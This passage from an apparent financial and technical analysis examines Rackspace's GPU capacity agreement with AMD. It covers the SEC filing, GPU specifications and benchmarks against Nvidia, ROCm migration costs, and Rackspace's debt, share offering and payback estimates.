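In their press release, the companies did not mention AMD's promise to buy unsold capacity, which is the contract's main benefit to Rackspace, or AMD's freedom to decline every deployment, which is the main limit on that benefit. They also left out AMD's right of first refusal.

### What the form of the filing implies

In its 8-K, Rackspace put the press release under Item 7.01 and described the terms under Item 8.01. It did not use Item 1.01, which is required when a company enters a "material definitive agreement" outside the ordinary course of its business.

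That choice suggests that Rackspace's lawyers considered the agreement ordinary business for a hosting company, or not material before any deployment existed. It does not suggest that the contract is unenforceable. The SEC's definition of a material definitive agreement includes conditional obligations, so the conditions alone would not have excused Rackspace from using Item 1.01. Nor does the choice mean that Rackspace thought the news unimportant, because companies use Item 8.01 to report events that they think investors will care about but that no other item requires them to disclose.

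Rackspace put its dry summary of the terms under Item 8.01, which legally counts as "filed", and the phrase "silicon to outcomes" under Item 7.01, which does not. A company avoids one kind of liability for misleading information if that information isn't filed, so Rackspace took more legal responsibility for the summary than for the phrase. The general ban on securities fraud covers both.

Rackspace attached the press release to the 8-K but not the contract. It might not have attached the contract even if it had used Item 1.01, because a company can wait and attach a material contract to its next quarterly report, the 10-Q, often with the prices redacted. For a contract signed in June, that would be the second-quarter 10-Q, and readers can look for the full text in its list of exhibits.

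Rackspace's later results announcements added little. In the second-quarter results, published in its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 10 August, Kandiah named AMD as one of the partners behind a new computing platform, but the company gave no further terms. Kearing's account of the November earnings call includes deployment targets but no figure for AMD's cap or the price threshold, the two numbers most needed to work out how much the contract is worth to Rackspace.

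### Similar support from Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia had already made a similar arrangement with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. In September 2025, CoreWeave told the SEC that Nvidia had placed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. The order requires Nvidia, through April 2032, to buy the capacity that CoreWeave's own customers do not use.

Nvidia's basic promise to CoreWeave resembles AMD's to Rackspace, but the CoreWeave deal was much further along when it was announced. CoreWeave and Nvidia had signed their master terms in 2023, and the 2025 announcement concerned a specific order under those terms, with a value and an end date. Rackspace announced only the master terms. To reach the same stage, Rackspace would have to report a deployment that AMD had accepted and the maximum AMD might have to pay. Nvidia also owned shares in CoreWeave, which gave it another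 reason to want CoreWeave to succeed, whereas Rackspace reported no AMD investment in its shares as part of the June agreement.

The Information reported in February 2026 that AMD was backing a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs to another cloud company, Crusoe, to buy AMD's chips. A loan guarantee is generally better for a lender than a promise to buy capacity, because the guarantor owes money if the borrower fails to repay for any reason. Under the Rackspace agreement, AMD pays only for machines that are installed, working and unsold. Rackspace mentioned no loan guarantee from AMD in June, though the companies could still add one when they settle the finances of a particular deployment.

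### The charge that such support is circular

Critics of these deals say that chipmakers are helping to pay for their own sales. Suppose Rackspace pays AMD $25 million for the 1,000 GPUs in the earlier example, a price invented for illustration. Rackspace borrows the money, and AMD's promise helps it get the loan. If customers are scarce, AMD rents 300 of the GPUs for three years at $1,000 a month each, which comes to $10.8 million. AMD would report a $25 million sale at the start and later pay Rackspace up to 43% of that amount.

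An investor who saw only the sale would overestimate how much outsiders wanted the chips. Making many such promises is also risky, because AMD would have to pay on most of them at once during a slump in demand for AI computing, when its chip sales would also be falling. The short-seller Jim Chanos has compared Nvidia's support for its customers with the practices of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent young telecoms companies money to buy its products in the late 1990s. Many of those companies failed after 2000, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

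Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying that its growth does not depend on financing its customers. Defenders of such deals can also point out that carmakers lend to car buyers and aircraft manufacturers sometimes help airlines with financing. Few people see a problem with this as long as most of the buyers want the product and can pay for it.

US accounting rules also address part of this problem by requiring a company that pays a customer more than a service is worth to subtract the excess from its revenue. This can apply even when the customer bought through an intermediary, such as a server maker. If AMD rented GPUs from Rackspace at well above the market price, it could not count the full sale as revenue and all the rent as an expense. The rule would not apply if AMD paid a fair price, even if it had little use for the machines.

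The charge matters very little to AMD's accounts because Rackspace's first deployment is tiny compared with AMD's data-centre revenue. The danger to AMD comes from all its promises to cloud companies combined, and this one is probably a small part of the total.

The charge is stronger as a warning about how to read Rackspace's future results, because AMD would be a paying customer for any capacity it bought under its promise. In the invented example, Rackspace could truthfully report that customers were paying for 90% of a deployment when hospitals, banks and other outside customers had rented only 60%. Unless Rackspace reports AMD's purchases separately, high utilisation will not be good evidence that regulated organisations want the service.

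## How much computing 30 MW provides and how AMD's chips compare

Rackspace has reserved electricity and floor space for AMD's products, so the amount of computing its customers get depends on which chips are installed and how much power each one uses. The two GPUs the companies named in June, the MI355X and the MI350P, share AMD's CDNA 4 design. The MI350P is roughly half of an MI355X, mounted on a card that fits an ordinary server.

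Most of the specifications below come from AMD's product page for the MI355X and AMD's brochure for the MI350P. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second.

| | MI355X | MI350P |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads its memory) | 8 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 10.1 petaflops | 4.6 petaflops |
| Maximum power | 1,400 W | 600 W, adjustable down to 450 W |
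| Form | Module for a purpose-built server | Card for a standard server slot |
| Cooling | Liquid at full power, with an air-cooled option | Air |
| Direct links to other GPUs | Seven | None |

Peak speeds are upper limits. StorageReview listed the MI350P's delivered speed with 4-bit numbers as about 2.3 petaflops, half its peak because electrical power and memory bandwidth limit the card. Delivered memory bandwidth was much closer to its peak, at 3.6 TB a second.

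### Why memory size matters

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a GPU must hold them in memory to run the model. If each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, which would barely fit on an MI350P. Engineers often shorten the parameters to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 35 GB, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

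AMD says one MI355X can hold a model of up to 520 billion parameters, according to CRN's *AMD*. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take 260 GB, leaving 28 GB of the chip's memory for everything else. At the same ratio of parameters to memory, an MI350P could hold about 260 billion. heise online's *AMD Instinct MI350P* puts the limit for a 32 GB workstation card at 40 to 50 billion. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need two MI355Xs or three MI350Ps.

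The memory left over after loading the model also matters, because the model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read so far while it answers. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer and more people use the model, so a GPU that barely holds the model can serve few users at once. A hospital that wanted an AI system to read patients' entire records would need far more spare memory than one that wanted help with short letters.

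When a model is too big for one GPU, engineers split it over several, which must exchange results for every token. An MI355X has seven links of 153 GB a second each, enough to connect it directly to every other GPU in an eight-GPU server. The MI350P sends everything through its server slot at up to 128 GB a second in total, about an eighth of the MI355X's combined rate, so it is better suited to models that fit on one card. It can also work as four separate GPUs with 36 GB each, and the X-ray model from the earlier example might need only one of them.

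Memory bandwidth limits how fast a single user gets an answer. Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, uses all its parameters for every token. An MI355X can read 35 GB of parameters about 229 times a second, so it can generate at most about 229 tokens a second for one user with the ordinary method of one token per reading. The limit for an MI350P is half that. GPUs generate many more tokens in total by processing many users' requests during each reading, so an answer costs much less on a busy GPU than on a lightly used one.

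### Why an air-cooled card suits older data centres

Data centres built before the AI boom mostly cool their servers by blowing cold air through them. Engineers typically designed the wiring and airflow for 5 to 15 kilowatts (kW) of power per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The eight MI355X chips in one server draw 11.2 kW at full power, before counting the rest of the server, so two such servers would overload most older racks.

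Air also carries heat away less effectively than liquid. AMD offers an air-cooled version of its MI355X platform, but uses liquid cooling to run each chip at the full 1,400 W. Liquid cooling requires pipes to metal plates on top of the chips, pumps, and equipment to release the heat outside. AMD warns that large GPU platforms can require expensive redesigns of a data centre's power and cooling, though it was promoting the MI350P at the time.

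Eight MI350Ps draw 4.8 kW, or 3.6 kW at the lower power setting, and the server's existing fans can cool them. Rackspace plans no significant new construction, so the card could let it start in existing rooms without waiting for liquid-cooling plumbing. ServeTheHome says the card is meant for customers who don't buy AI hardware by the rack, which fits a hospital that wants a few dedicated servers.

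If the equipment were spread out at 10 kW per rack, however, 30 MW of machines would fill 3,000 racks, compared with 300 at 100 kW per rack. Rackspace would then need more floor space and cables, and large models that span several servers would run less efficiently.

### Estimating the number of GPUs

AMD and Rackspace have not published a chip count, but it is possible to estimate one:

number of GPUs = site power ÷ (building overhead factor × power per GPU)

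The power per GPU has to include a share of the power used by the server's CPUs, memory, networking and fans. Suppose the total is 2 kW per GPU. If all 30 MW (30,000 kW) reaches the machines, the overhead factor is 1 and there is enough power for 15,000 GPUs. If the 30 MW must also run the cooling and other building equipment, and the overhead factor is 1.3, there is enough for about 11,500.

For the MI355X, 2 kW per chip is a reasonable guess. The chip itself can draw 1.4 kW, which leaves 0.6 kW for its share of everything else, or 4.8 kW across a server with eight GPUs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of AI chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis, used about 2 MW for just over 1,000 chips, which is also nearly 2 kW each. This is only a rough check because those chips included older and smaller models as well as the MI355X.

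Figures for Nvidia's systems vary more. In results that Nvidia (2026) published in November, a system with 48 GB300 GPUs operated at 60 kW, or 1.25 kW per GPU. One with 32 GPUs of the newer Vera Rubin generation operated at about 101 kW, or 3.15 kW per GPU. The lower figure can't apply to an MI355X at full power, but the higher one suggests that the chips Rackspace could install in 2028 may each use much more power.

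The overhead factor could also be higher than 1.3. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators, has found an average of roughly 1.55 in recent years, though new buildings usually have less overhead than old ones.

| Assumptions | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|
| 2 kW per GPU, all 30 MW reaches the machines | 15,000 |
| 2 kW per GPU, overhead factor 1.3 | 11,500 |
| 2 kW per GPU, overhead factor 1.55 | 9,700 |
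| 3.15 kW per GPU, all 30 MW reaches the machines | 9,500 |
| MI350P cards at an assumed 1 kW each, all 30 MW reaches the machines | 30,000 |

The first and last rows are close to equal in total computing power, because the last row has about twice as many chips but each MI350P has only about half the computing power of an MI355X.

If CPU-only servers used a fifth of the 30 MW, the number of GPUs would fall from 15,000 to 12,000. The 17 MW that Rackspace plans to have running by the end of 2027 would support at most about 8,500 GPUs at 2 kW each.

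### AMD's much larger agreements

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts (GW) of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026. In February 2026, Meta agreed to deploy up to 6 GW. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, so Rackspace's 30 MW is 0.5% of either agreement and 3% of OpenAI's first gigawatt. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if it meets certain targets.

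Training the largest models can occupy tens of thousands of closely connected GPUs for months. Rackspace could not compete for that work with 30 MW, especially if it divided the equipment among several sites. A small buyer also has less influence over price. If chips are scarce, AMD has obvious reasons to supply OpenAI and Meta first, and its engineers will probably spend more time on those companies' problems than on a hospital's.

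For inference, though, 30 MW is a lot. One AMD server produced 100,282 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B in an April test, according to StorageReview. If a summary of a patient's notes takes 500 tokens, that is about 200 summaries a second. A hospital running a larger model on long records at irregular times would get far fewer, but even 1% of that rate would be two summaries a second, or about 170,000 a day, from one server. 11,500 GPUs would fill more than 1,400 servers.

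For ordinary clinical paperwork, Rackspace is more likely to have too few customers than too little computing. AI agents could change this, because an agent may read and write many thousands of tokens to finish one task.

### Tests against Nvidia's chips

The best-known comparison is MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Each test fixes a model, a set of questions and a minimum accuracy, and companies submit the speeds they reach. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) recommends comparing results only within the "closed" division, where everyone must use the same model.

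MLPerf tests machines in several settings. In the offline setting, the machine gets all the questions at once and can process them in any order, much as it could if a hospital wanted old records summarised overnight. In the server setting, questions arrive at irregular times and the machine must answer within a time limit. The interactive setting has a tighter limit, closer to what a doctor waiting at a screen would need.

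MLCommons published version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference in April 2026 and version 6.1 in September. The April comparison comes from StorageReview, and the September comparisons come from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The B300, GB200 and GB300 all belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Round | Model | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Llama 2 70B | One MI355X server and one B300 server | AMD reached 92% of Nvidia's speed offline, 93% in the server setting and 104% in the interactive setting |
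| September | Llama 2 70B | MI355X and GB200 | AMD was faster |
| September | GPT-OSS-120B | MI355X and GB300, with 8 and with 72 GPUs | Nvidia was faster at both sizes |
| September | DeepSeek-R1 | 512 MI355Xs, and 288 GPUs in Nvidia's systems | AMD had the highest total offline and in the server setting |

The DeepSeek-R1 result is weak evidence of which chip is better, since the AMD system had 78% more GPUs. Llama 2 70B gives a fairer comparison, but Meta released it in 2023 and few buyers would choose it now. Nvidia won on GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which is closer to what a hospital might run. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* makes a similar complaint about the April round, in which AMD, Nvidia and Intel chose different models and system sizes and each advertised the numbers that suited it.

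Even so, the MI355X is a serious competitor to the Blackwell chips. In April, server makers and other partners got within 4% of AMD's own MLPerf scores, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. This is encouraging for Rackspace, which will buy finished servers from such companies. AMD also entered the MI350P in MLPerf in September, according to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, so buyers can check that card's results separately.

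MLPerf submitters tune their software for each test, and Digital Matters warns that a rented machine may run much slower without that tuning. To approximate ordinary use more closely, Quilici and colleagues ran publicly available software on recorded work by coding agents, with contexts of up to a million tokens, and checked the accuracy of every result. They concluded in August that Nvidia did very well on many leading models and that AMD did well on some, in particular comparisons. Because results vary by model, a buyer should test the one it plans to use.

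SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* adds that the chip rents for noticeably less per hour than Nvidia's B200 and has more memory, but lists its power draw and the state of AMD's software as drawbacks. A slightly slower chip can still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. Because Rackspace has a fixed amount of power, it has to consider speed per kilowatt as well as speed per dollar.

Software can change the ranking. Moreh, a South Korean company, said in November that MI355Xs running its inference software had more than twice the throughput of B200s (Wang, 2026, *South Korea's Moreh claims AMD MI355X delivers over twice Nvidia B200's inference throughput*). Moreh ran the tests itself and sells the software. The two chips were about level on Llama 2 70B in April's MLPerf round, so if Moreh's result is right, most of the advantage probably comes from its software or its choice of test.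 Nvidia has also gained from software, which alone made some of its results up to 1.6 times faster between April and September, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

Nvidia's newer system, Vera Rubin, is a harder problem for the MI355X. In a new MLCommons test of AI agents running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, Nvidia reported that Vera Rubin produced about 410 tokens a second per kilowatt, against 37 for the GB300. Both systems had to give each user an average of at least 50 tokens a second. MLCommons has not yet verified the Vera Rubin result.

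That elevenfold gap comes from a test setting that put the older system at a disadvantage. The 48 GB300s handled only 48 requests at a time, one per GPU, while 32 Vera Rubin GPUs handled 1,024. In September's MLPerf round, Vera Rubin was only 95% faster than the GB300. Vera Rubin's advantage on a hospital's work could fall between those two results or outside them, but a competitor using it would probably get much more from 30 MW than Rackspace would from MI355Xs.

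AMD's response is the MI455X, which has 432 GB of memory and a peak speed of 40 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, about four times that of the MI355X, according to *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth* (Mujtaba, 2026). The agreement covers successor chips, so Rackspace could install the MI455X in later phases. But AMD built the MI455X mainly for dense, liquid-cooled racks, so Rackspace would have to solve the cooling problem that the MI350P avoids.

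### ROCm, CUDA and the cost of switching

A programmer needs special software to divide a calculation among a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units. Nvidia released CUDA for this purpose in 2007, and AI researchers have used it ever since. It includes a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of fast, ready-made routines. Nvidia supports it only on its own GPUs.

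AMD followed with ROCm in 2016. Most of ROCm is open source, so anyone can read and change that code. ROCm's programming language, HIP, closely imitates CUDA, and AMD provides tools that translate much CUDA code automatically.

The work needed to move from CUDA to ROCm depends on how the customer built its program. Many AI engineers never write CUDA themselves. They use PyTorch, a toolkit that calls CUDA or ROCm for them, and a model written entirely in PyTorch may run on AMD's GPUs with few or no changes. In its brochure for the MI350P, AMD promises migration "without code rewrites, retraining, or rearchitecting deployments". This is realistic for common models but optimistic as a general promise.

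Programs that use hand-written CUDA routines are harder to move. AMD's tools may translate such a routine correctly and still leave it slow, because its author tuned it for Nvidia's hardware. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's Instinct GPUs use groups of 64. An engineer who understands both kinds of GPU may need days or weeks to recover the lost speed.

A hospital that buys finished X-ray software requiring CUDA may have no access to the code. In that case, only the maker can adapt the software for AMD's chips, and the maker may decide that a few customers don't justify the work.

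Switching to AMD's chips would also involve testing, because two kinds of GPU can give slightly different answers from the same model. This is partly because they add up long lists of numbers in different orders, rounding as they go. If the X-ray program raises an alarm when its score reaches 0.5, a scan that scores 0.5001 on Nvidia's chip and 0.4999 on AMD's would raise an alarm only on Nvidia's. Such cases should be rare, but the hospital would want to run several thousand old X-rays on both systems and compare the results. If a regulator has approved the software as a medical device, its maker may also have to show that it works equally well on the new hardware.

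AMD's chips may be a better fit for Rackspace's fuller services than for Bare Metal AMD Instinct, where each customer would have to do this work alone. In the fuller services, Rackspace could do most of the work once for a popular model and then offer that model to many customers.

CUDA's lead probably matters most for new models, since developers usually get them working on Nvidia's GPUs first. Nvidia pointed out that it was the only company to submit results for every new model and setting in April's MLPerf round. Entry is voluntary, so AMD's absence from some tests does not prove that its chips would have done badly. The gap may be shrinking. Quilici and colleagues counted more than 70 improvements that programmers had made to AI-serving software with the help of the group's test. Many were in free programs that run on both companies' chips.

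### Dividing work between CPUs and GPUs

In the June release, AMD and Rackspace promised to "route each workload to the right compute" but did not explain how. Other cloud systems usually route workloads in two stages.

First, engineers decide where each program will run. They label every server with the equipment it contains and specify how much memory each program needs and whether it requires a GPU. Scheduling software then finds a suitable server. AMD's software for the MI350P uses Kubernetes, a common scheduler, for this. A program may stay on the same server for hours or weeks.

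The second stage happens with every request. A program called a gateway checks who is asking and what data they may see, then chooses among the models that are already running. It can follow simple rules, such as using a small model on a CPU to sort letters by department and a large model on a GPU to summarise long records. Its choice can also depend on queue lengths and how soon the user needs an answer. For a regulated customer, the gateway should record which model handled each request, so an auditor can trace the decision later.

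Besides searching databases and running the ordinary programs an AI agent uses, CPUs can run small models. A server CPU from AMD's 2024 generation reads its memory at about 0.6 TB a second. A 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 GB, so the CPU could read it about 170 times a second, fast enough for one person or a few. It could read one with 70 billion parameters only about 17 times a second, compared with 229 for an MI355X. The GPU is also far better at serving many people at once, because it can do much more arithmetic during each reading.

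A company that already has spare CPU capacity can save money by using it for small or occasional jobs. But if thousands of requests arrive every minute, even a small model may be cheaper to run on a GPU.

Some systems try a small model first and turn to a large one only when the answer seems inadequate. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much to run. Trying it first on 1,000 requests costs as much as sending 100 to the large model. If 300 requests then need the large model as well, the total cost is that of 400 large-model requests instead of 1,000. The saving depends on noticing bad answers, which is easy when the task is to find a date in a letter but hard when it is to summarise a patient's history, because a small model might leave out an allergy and still produce a fluent summary.

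MLPerf's September round included a test much like the earlier example of a doctor asking about a patient's drug reactions. According to Digital Matters, the test times the whole process from searching the documents to writing the answer, so it could eventually measure how well EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs perform together. AMD did not list it among its September entries. AMD also has not submitted an MLPerf result for an EPYC CPU running a model by itself. Intel was the only company to enter a CPU alone in either round. The public evidence for AMD's GPUs is therefore much better than the evidence for the savings Rackspace expects from pairing them with AMD's CPUs.

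## Whether Rackspace can finance the equipment and earn back its cost

Rackspace has to buy or lease the machines before customers can pay to use them. It expects to spend about $75 million on its first deployment. If that covers the 2 MW it planned for the end of 2026, all 30 MW would cost more than $1.1 billion at the same rate. That is more than Rackspace's stock market value in November, and it already has about $2.8 billion of debt.

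### Rackspace's accounts in mid-2026

Rackspace had $111 million in cash on 30 June 2026. Its total liquidity was $202 million, counting both cash and what it could still borrow from a revolving credit facility, which works somewhat like a credit card. Liquidity had been $295 million three months earlier, according to results announced in May (Rackspace Technology, 2026). Cash rose slightly over those three months, so the decline came entirely from a drop in the amount Rackspace could still borrow.

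Besides the debt, Rackspace owed $359 million on finance leases and $47 million on similar arrangements. Under a finance lease, a leasing company buys equipment and Rackspace pays for it over several years. Together with the debt, these obligations come to about $3.2 billion, eleven times the adjusted EBITDA Rackspace expects for 2026. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it doesn't deduct the cost of debt or of equipment wearing out. Rackspace's adjusted version also doesn't deduct restructuring costs or the shares it gives employees as pay.

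Rackspace lost $68 million in the second quarter, up from $55 million a year earlier. Its loss for the first half was only $59 million because it recorded a $62.5 million gain from retiring debt for less than its recorded value. Without that gain, the half-year loss would have been about $122 million.

Some of the loss comes from writing down the value of past acquisitions, which uses no cash, so cash flow is a better guide to whether Rackspace can buy GPUs. In the first half of 2026, its operations used $26 million in cash. It also spent $31 million on equipment and $35 million to repay leases and similar arrangements. It covered this spending by borrowing $103 million more than it repaid.

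Rackspace's operations may bring in more money in the second half of the year, as they did in 2025, when $130 million of the year's $151 million came after June. But the twelve-month total has fallen from $146 million in the year to September 2025 (Rackspace Technology, 2025) to $104 million in the year to June 2026.

Third-quarter adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, rose 8.5% from a year earlier to $75 million, according to Kearing, as savings on staff, marketing and bad debts outweighed a fall in gross profit.

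### Why Rackspace pays more interest than its accounts show

Rackspace recorded interest expense of $34 million for the second quarter, or about $137 million at a yearly rate, but it forecasts "non-GAAP other expense" of $220 million to $230 million for 2026. A non-GAAP figure is one that a company adjusts in its own way, departing from the standard American accounting rules (GAAP). Such adjustments usually make results look better, but here the adjusted figure looks worse and is more realistic.

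Since Rackspace refinanced much of its debt in March 2024, its recorded interest expense has been lower than the interest its loan contracts require, because of how it accounts for the new loans. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded $34 million of interest, $18 million less than the roughly $52 million its contracts required. Other financing costs, mainly from selling customers' unpaid invoices to a bank, added about $4 million. The total was about $56 million for the quarter, or $225 million a year, which is the middle of the forecast range.

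The likely explanation is an accounting rule for borrowers whose lenders have given them concessions. Under that rule, a borrower can count some future interest as part of its debt. Paying that interest later reduces the recorded debt instead of adding to expenses. Rackspace's cash-flow statement fits this explanation. In the first half of 2026, its contractual interest was about $97 million, but it listed only $60 million as cash paid for interest. The $37 million difference equals the accounting adjustment for the same period, so Rackspace probably listed it under repayments of debt. If so, the recorded $2.8 billion includes some future interest, and Rackspace borrowed less than that.

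Interest leaves Rackspace very little to spend on GPUs. If it earns $290 million of adjusted EBITDA in 2026 and pays $225 million in interest and similar costs, it will have $65 million left. It spent $67 million on ordinary equipment and lease repayments in the first six months alone.

### What the equipment costs

In June, Rackspace told investors that it had identified sources of financing for the first deployment, according to Quartr. In July, *Rackspace Technology Pivots to AI Infrastructure and Slashes Revenue Outlook* (Raghunath, 2026) put the cost at roughly $75 million, the middle of Rackspace's earlier range of $50 million to $100 million. It also reported that Rackspace planned to have nearly 2 MW running by the end of 2026.

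Dividing $75 million by 2 MW gives an estimate of $37.5 million per MW, though Rackspace may not have meant the two figures to cover exactly the same machines. The earlier range gives $25 million to $50 million per MW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. As a rough check, that equipment works out to about $35 million per MW, close to the Rackspace estimate.

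At $37.5 million per MW, the 17 MW of AMD computing planned for the end of 2027 would cost about $640 million, and the full 30 MW would cost $1.125 billion. Later chips may cost more per MW, though they should also do more work.

### Selling new shares

On 9 July, Rackspace arranged an at-the-market offering, which lets it sell new shares gradually at the current market price. Goldman Sachs will sell up to $250 million of shares at Rackspace's request for a 1.5% commission, so Rackspace could receive about $246 million. Rackspace can stop the sales at any time, and Goldman Sachs doesn't have to buy shares it can't sell.

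Rackspace pays no interest on the money it raises by selling shares and never has to repay it, which is valuable to a company with so much debt. But selling new shares dilutes existing shareholders, because each old share becomes a smaller part of the company. The lower the share price, the more shares Rackspace must sell to raise the same amount.

The table shows the effect of Rackspace selling the full $250 million of shares at a single price, starting from the 251.7 million shares outstanding on 30 June. The July prices come from *rackspace class action lawsuit* (2026) by Bleichmar Fonti & Auld (BFA Law).

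| Share price | New shares needed | New shareholders' part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $6.58 (8 July, the day before the announcement) | 38 million | 13% |
| $4.37 (9 July, at the close) | 57 million | 19% |
| $2.72 (9 November, at midday) | 92 million | 27% |

At the November price, someone who owned 1% of Rackspace would end up with 0.73%. Apollo's holding would fall to about 38% if it neither bought nor sold.

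When Rackspace sells new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller part of a company that has more cash, so dilution doesn't automatically make them poorer. They lose if Rackspace sells the shares for less than they are worth or spends the money badly. An investor who thinks the shares are worth $4 would prefer that Rackspace not sell them at $2.72, even to buy good machines.

The June accounts predate the share sale programme, so any proceeds would first appear in the accounts for the quarter to 30 September. Rackspace excluded possible share sales from its forecast loss per share because they would depend on the share price and market conditions. Even the full $246 million would pay for only about 6.6 MW of equipment at $37.5 million per MW.

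### Loans, leases and job cuts

Most of the money would therefore have to come from lenders or leasing companies. Rackspace regularly leases equipment, and acquired $18 million of it through finance leases in the first half of 2026, but equipping 30 MW this way would require far more leasing.

If lenders and leasing companies paid for 80% of the equipment, or $900 million, Rackspace would have to provide the other $225 million, slightly less than the $250 million the share programme could raise. The 80% is an assumption, but financing on that scale would let the share programme support a $1.1 billion project.

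A new lender would want a claim on the GPUs if Rackspace failed to pay. Some of Rackspace's existing loans are "first lien", meaning those lenders have first claim on the assets pledged to them. The companies could keep the new GPUs separate by putting them in a subsidiary that borrows on its own, as other cloud companies have done. AMD's promise to buy some unsold capacity would also help, but only for deployments AMD accepts.

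An extra $900 million would take Rackspace's debt and lease obligations to about $4.1 billion. If the AI business earned the $225 million to $300 million of yearly EBITDA implied by the July forecast, and the rest of the company kept earning $290 million, the ratio of those obligations to EBITDA would fall from eleven to seven or eight. Rackspace would then be in a stronger position despite borrowing more. The danger is that it would take on the debt before the AI business earned that money.

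In July, Rackspace removed a near-term problem by extending the arrangement under which it sells unpaid customer invoices to PNC Bank to get cash early. The arrangement was due to expire in September 2026 and now runs until July 2029, although it can end sooner if Rackspace's revolving credit expires first. Its limit can also rise from $300 million to as much as $350 million. This helps with day-to-day bills but is a poor way to buy machines that take years to earn back their cost.

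Rackspace expects its job cuts to save $75 million to $85 million a year once complete, after one-time costs of $14 million to $19 million. It intends to reinvest a significant part of the savings in AI, but only some of that money would go to equipment, because it would also fund engineers who work with customers. Even if all the savings went to equipment, they would buy only about 2 MW of the planned 30 MW each year.

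### The revenue and margin forecasts

In July, Rackspace forecast annual revenue of $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, or $450 million to $600 million at 30 MW. The company expected EBITDA margins above 50%, according to Quartr, so more than half of the revenue would remain after the costs of running the service.

By November the forecast was higher. Rackspace expected to have 20 to 22 MW in operation by the end of 2027, which could bring in annual revenue of $420 million to $460 million, or about $21 million per MW, at EBITDA margins above 60%. At a 60% margin, EBITDA would be $252 million to $276 million a year, almost as much as Rackspace expects for the whole company in 2026. Rackspace would reach that annual rate only once the machines were fully in use, so the forecast does not mean it will receive $420 million during 2027.

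The two forecasts cover different equipment. The November figures include Nvidia machines for Together AI, while the 17 MW planned for the same date covers only AMD computing. Subtracting that 17 MW from the November total leaves 3 to 5 MW for Together AI, whose contract should bring in $380 million over several years. If the contract lasts five years, it would bring in $76 million a year, and the AMD equipment would have to earn $20 million to $23 million per MW a year to meet the forecast. If it lasts three years, the AMD equipment would have to earn $17 million to $20 million. The rise since July may therefore come partly from Nvidia's chips and may be weak evidence of what AMD's can earn.

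The Together AI contract is also useful evidence about prices, since a customer has agreed to pay them. Over five years, it would bring in $15 million to $25 million per MW a year, which makes Rackspace's July forecast look plausible. But the contract is for Nvidia's GB300 systems, and AMD's MI355X probably rents for less.

Converting the forecast to an hourly rent is another way to judge it. At 2 kW per GPU, a megawatt supports 500 GPUs, which can provide 4.38 million GPU-hours a year. To earn $15 million to $20 million, Rackspace would need to charge about $3.40 to $4.60 per GPU-hour and rent out every GPU all year. If a fifth of them were idle on average, it would need to charge about $4.30 to $5.70.

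Rackspace could justify charging more than the usual GPU rental price for its fuller services, but would find that much harder to do for Bare Metal AMD Instinct. CPU servers also complicate the calculation, because Rackspace does not rent them by the GPU-hour.

### How long the equipment would take to pay for itself

Payback time is the cost of the equipment divided by the cash it earns each year. If the equipment costs $37.5 million per MW and each MW brings in $20 million of revenue a year at a 50% EBITDA margin, EBITDA would be $10 million per MW a year, and payback would take 3.75 years.

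That calculation excludes interest. The last column below includes it, assuming that Rackspace borrows the whole cost at an illustrative 10% a year and uses all the EBITDA to pay the interest and then the principal.

| Forecast | Yearly revenue per MW | Yearly EBITDA per MW | Payback without interest | Payback with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, low end | $15 million | $7.5 million | 5.0 years | 7.3 years |
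| July, high end | $20 million | $10 million | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| November | $21 million | $12.6 million | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |

Under the November forecast, this would be a good investment if Rackspace could fill the machines quickly and hold its prices. At the low end of the July forecast, the chips might be obsolete before they earned back their cost. The middle row's payback period without interest would fall to 2.5 years if the equipment cost $25 million per MW, and rise to five years at $50 million.

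### What happens if revenue falls

Most of the cost of running a GPU stays the same when nobody is using it, because Rackspace still has to pay for the room, the engineers and the maintenance. Electricity use falls, but the saving is small. A megawatt of equipment running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose each megawatt brings in $20 million a year and has $10 million of fixed costs. If Rackspace loses 30% of that revenue, it receives $14 million but still pays the $10 million. EBITDA falls from $10 million to $4 million, a drop of 60%, and the payback time, excluding interest, rises from 3.75 years to more than nine. If it loses half its revenue, EBITDA is zero.

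With all 30 MW in place, a 30% loss of revenue would leave $120 million of EBITDA a year. Interest on $900 million of loans at 10% would take $90 million of that in the first year. Rackspace would have only $30 million left to repay the loans, and it would still have to pay its older debts.

Revenue could fall by 30% because 30% of the GPUs had no customers, or because every customer paid 30% less. AMD's purchases of unsold capacity could help with unused GPUs, but not necessarily with lower prices.

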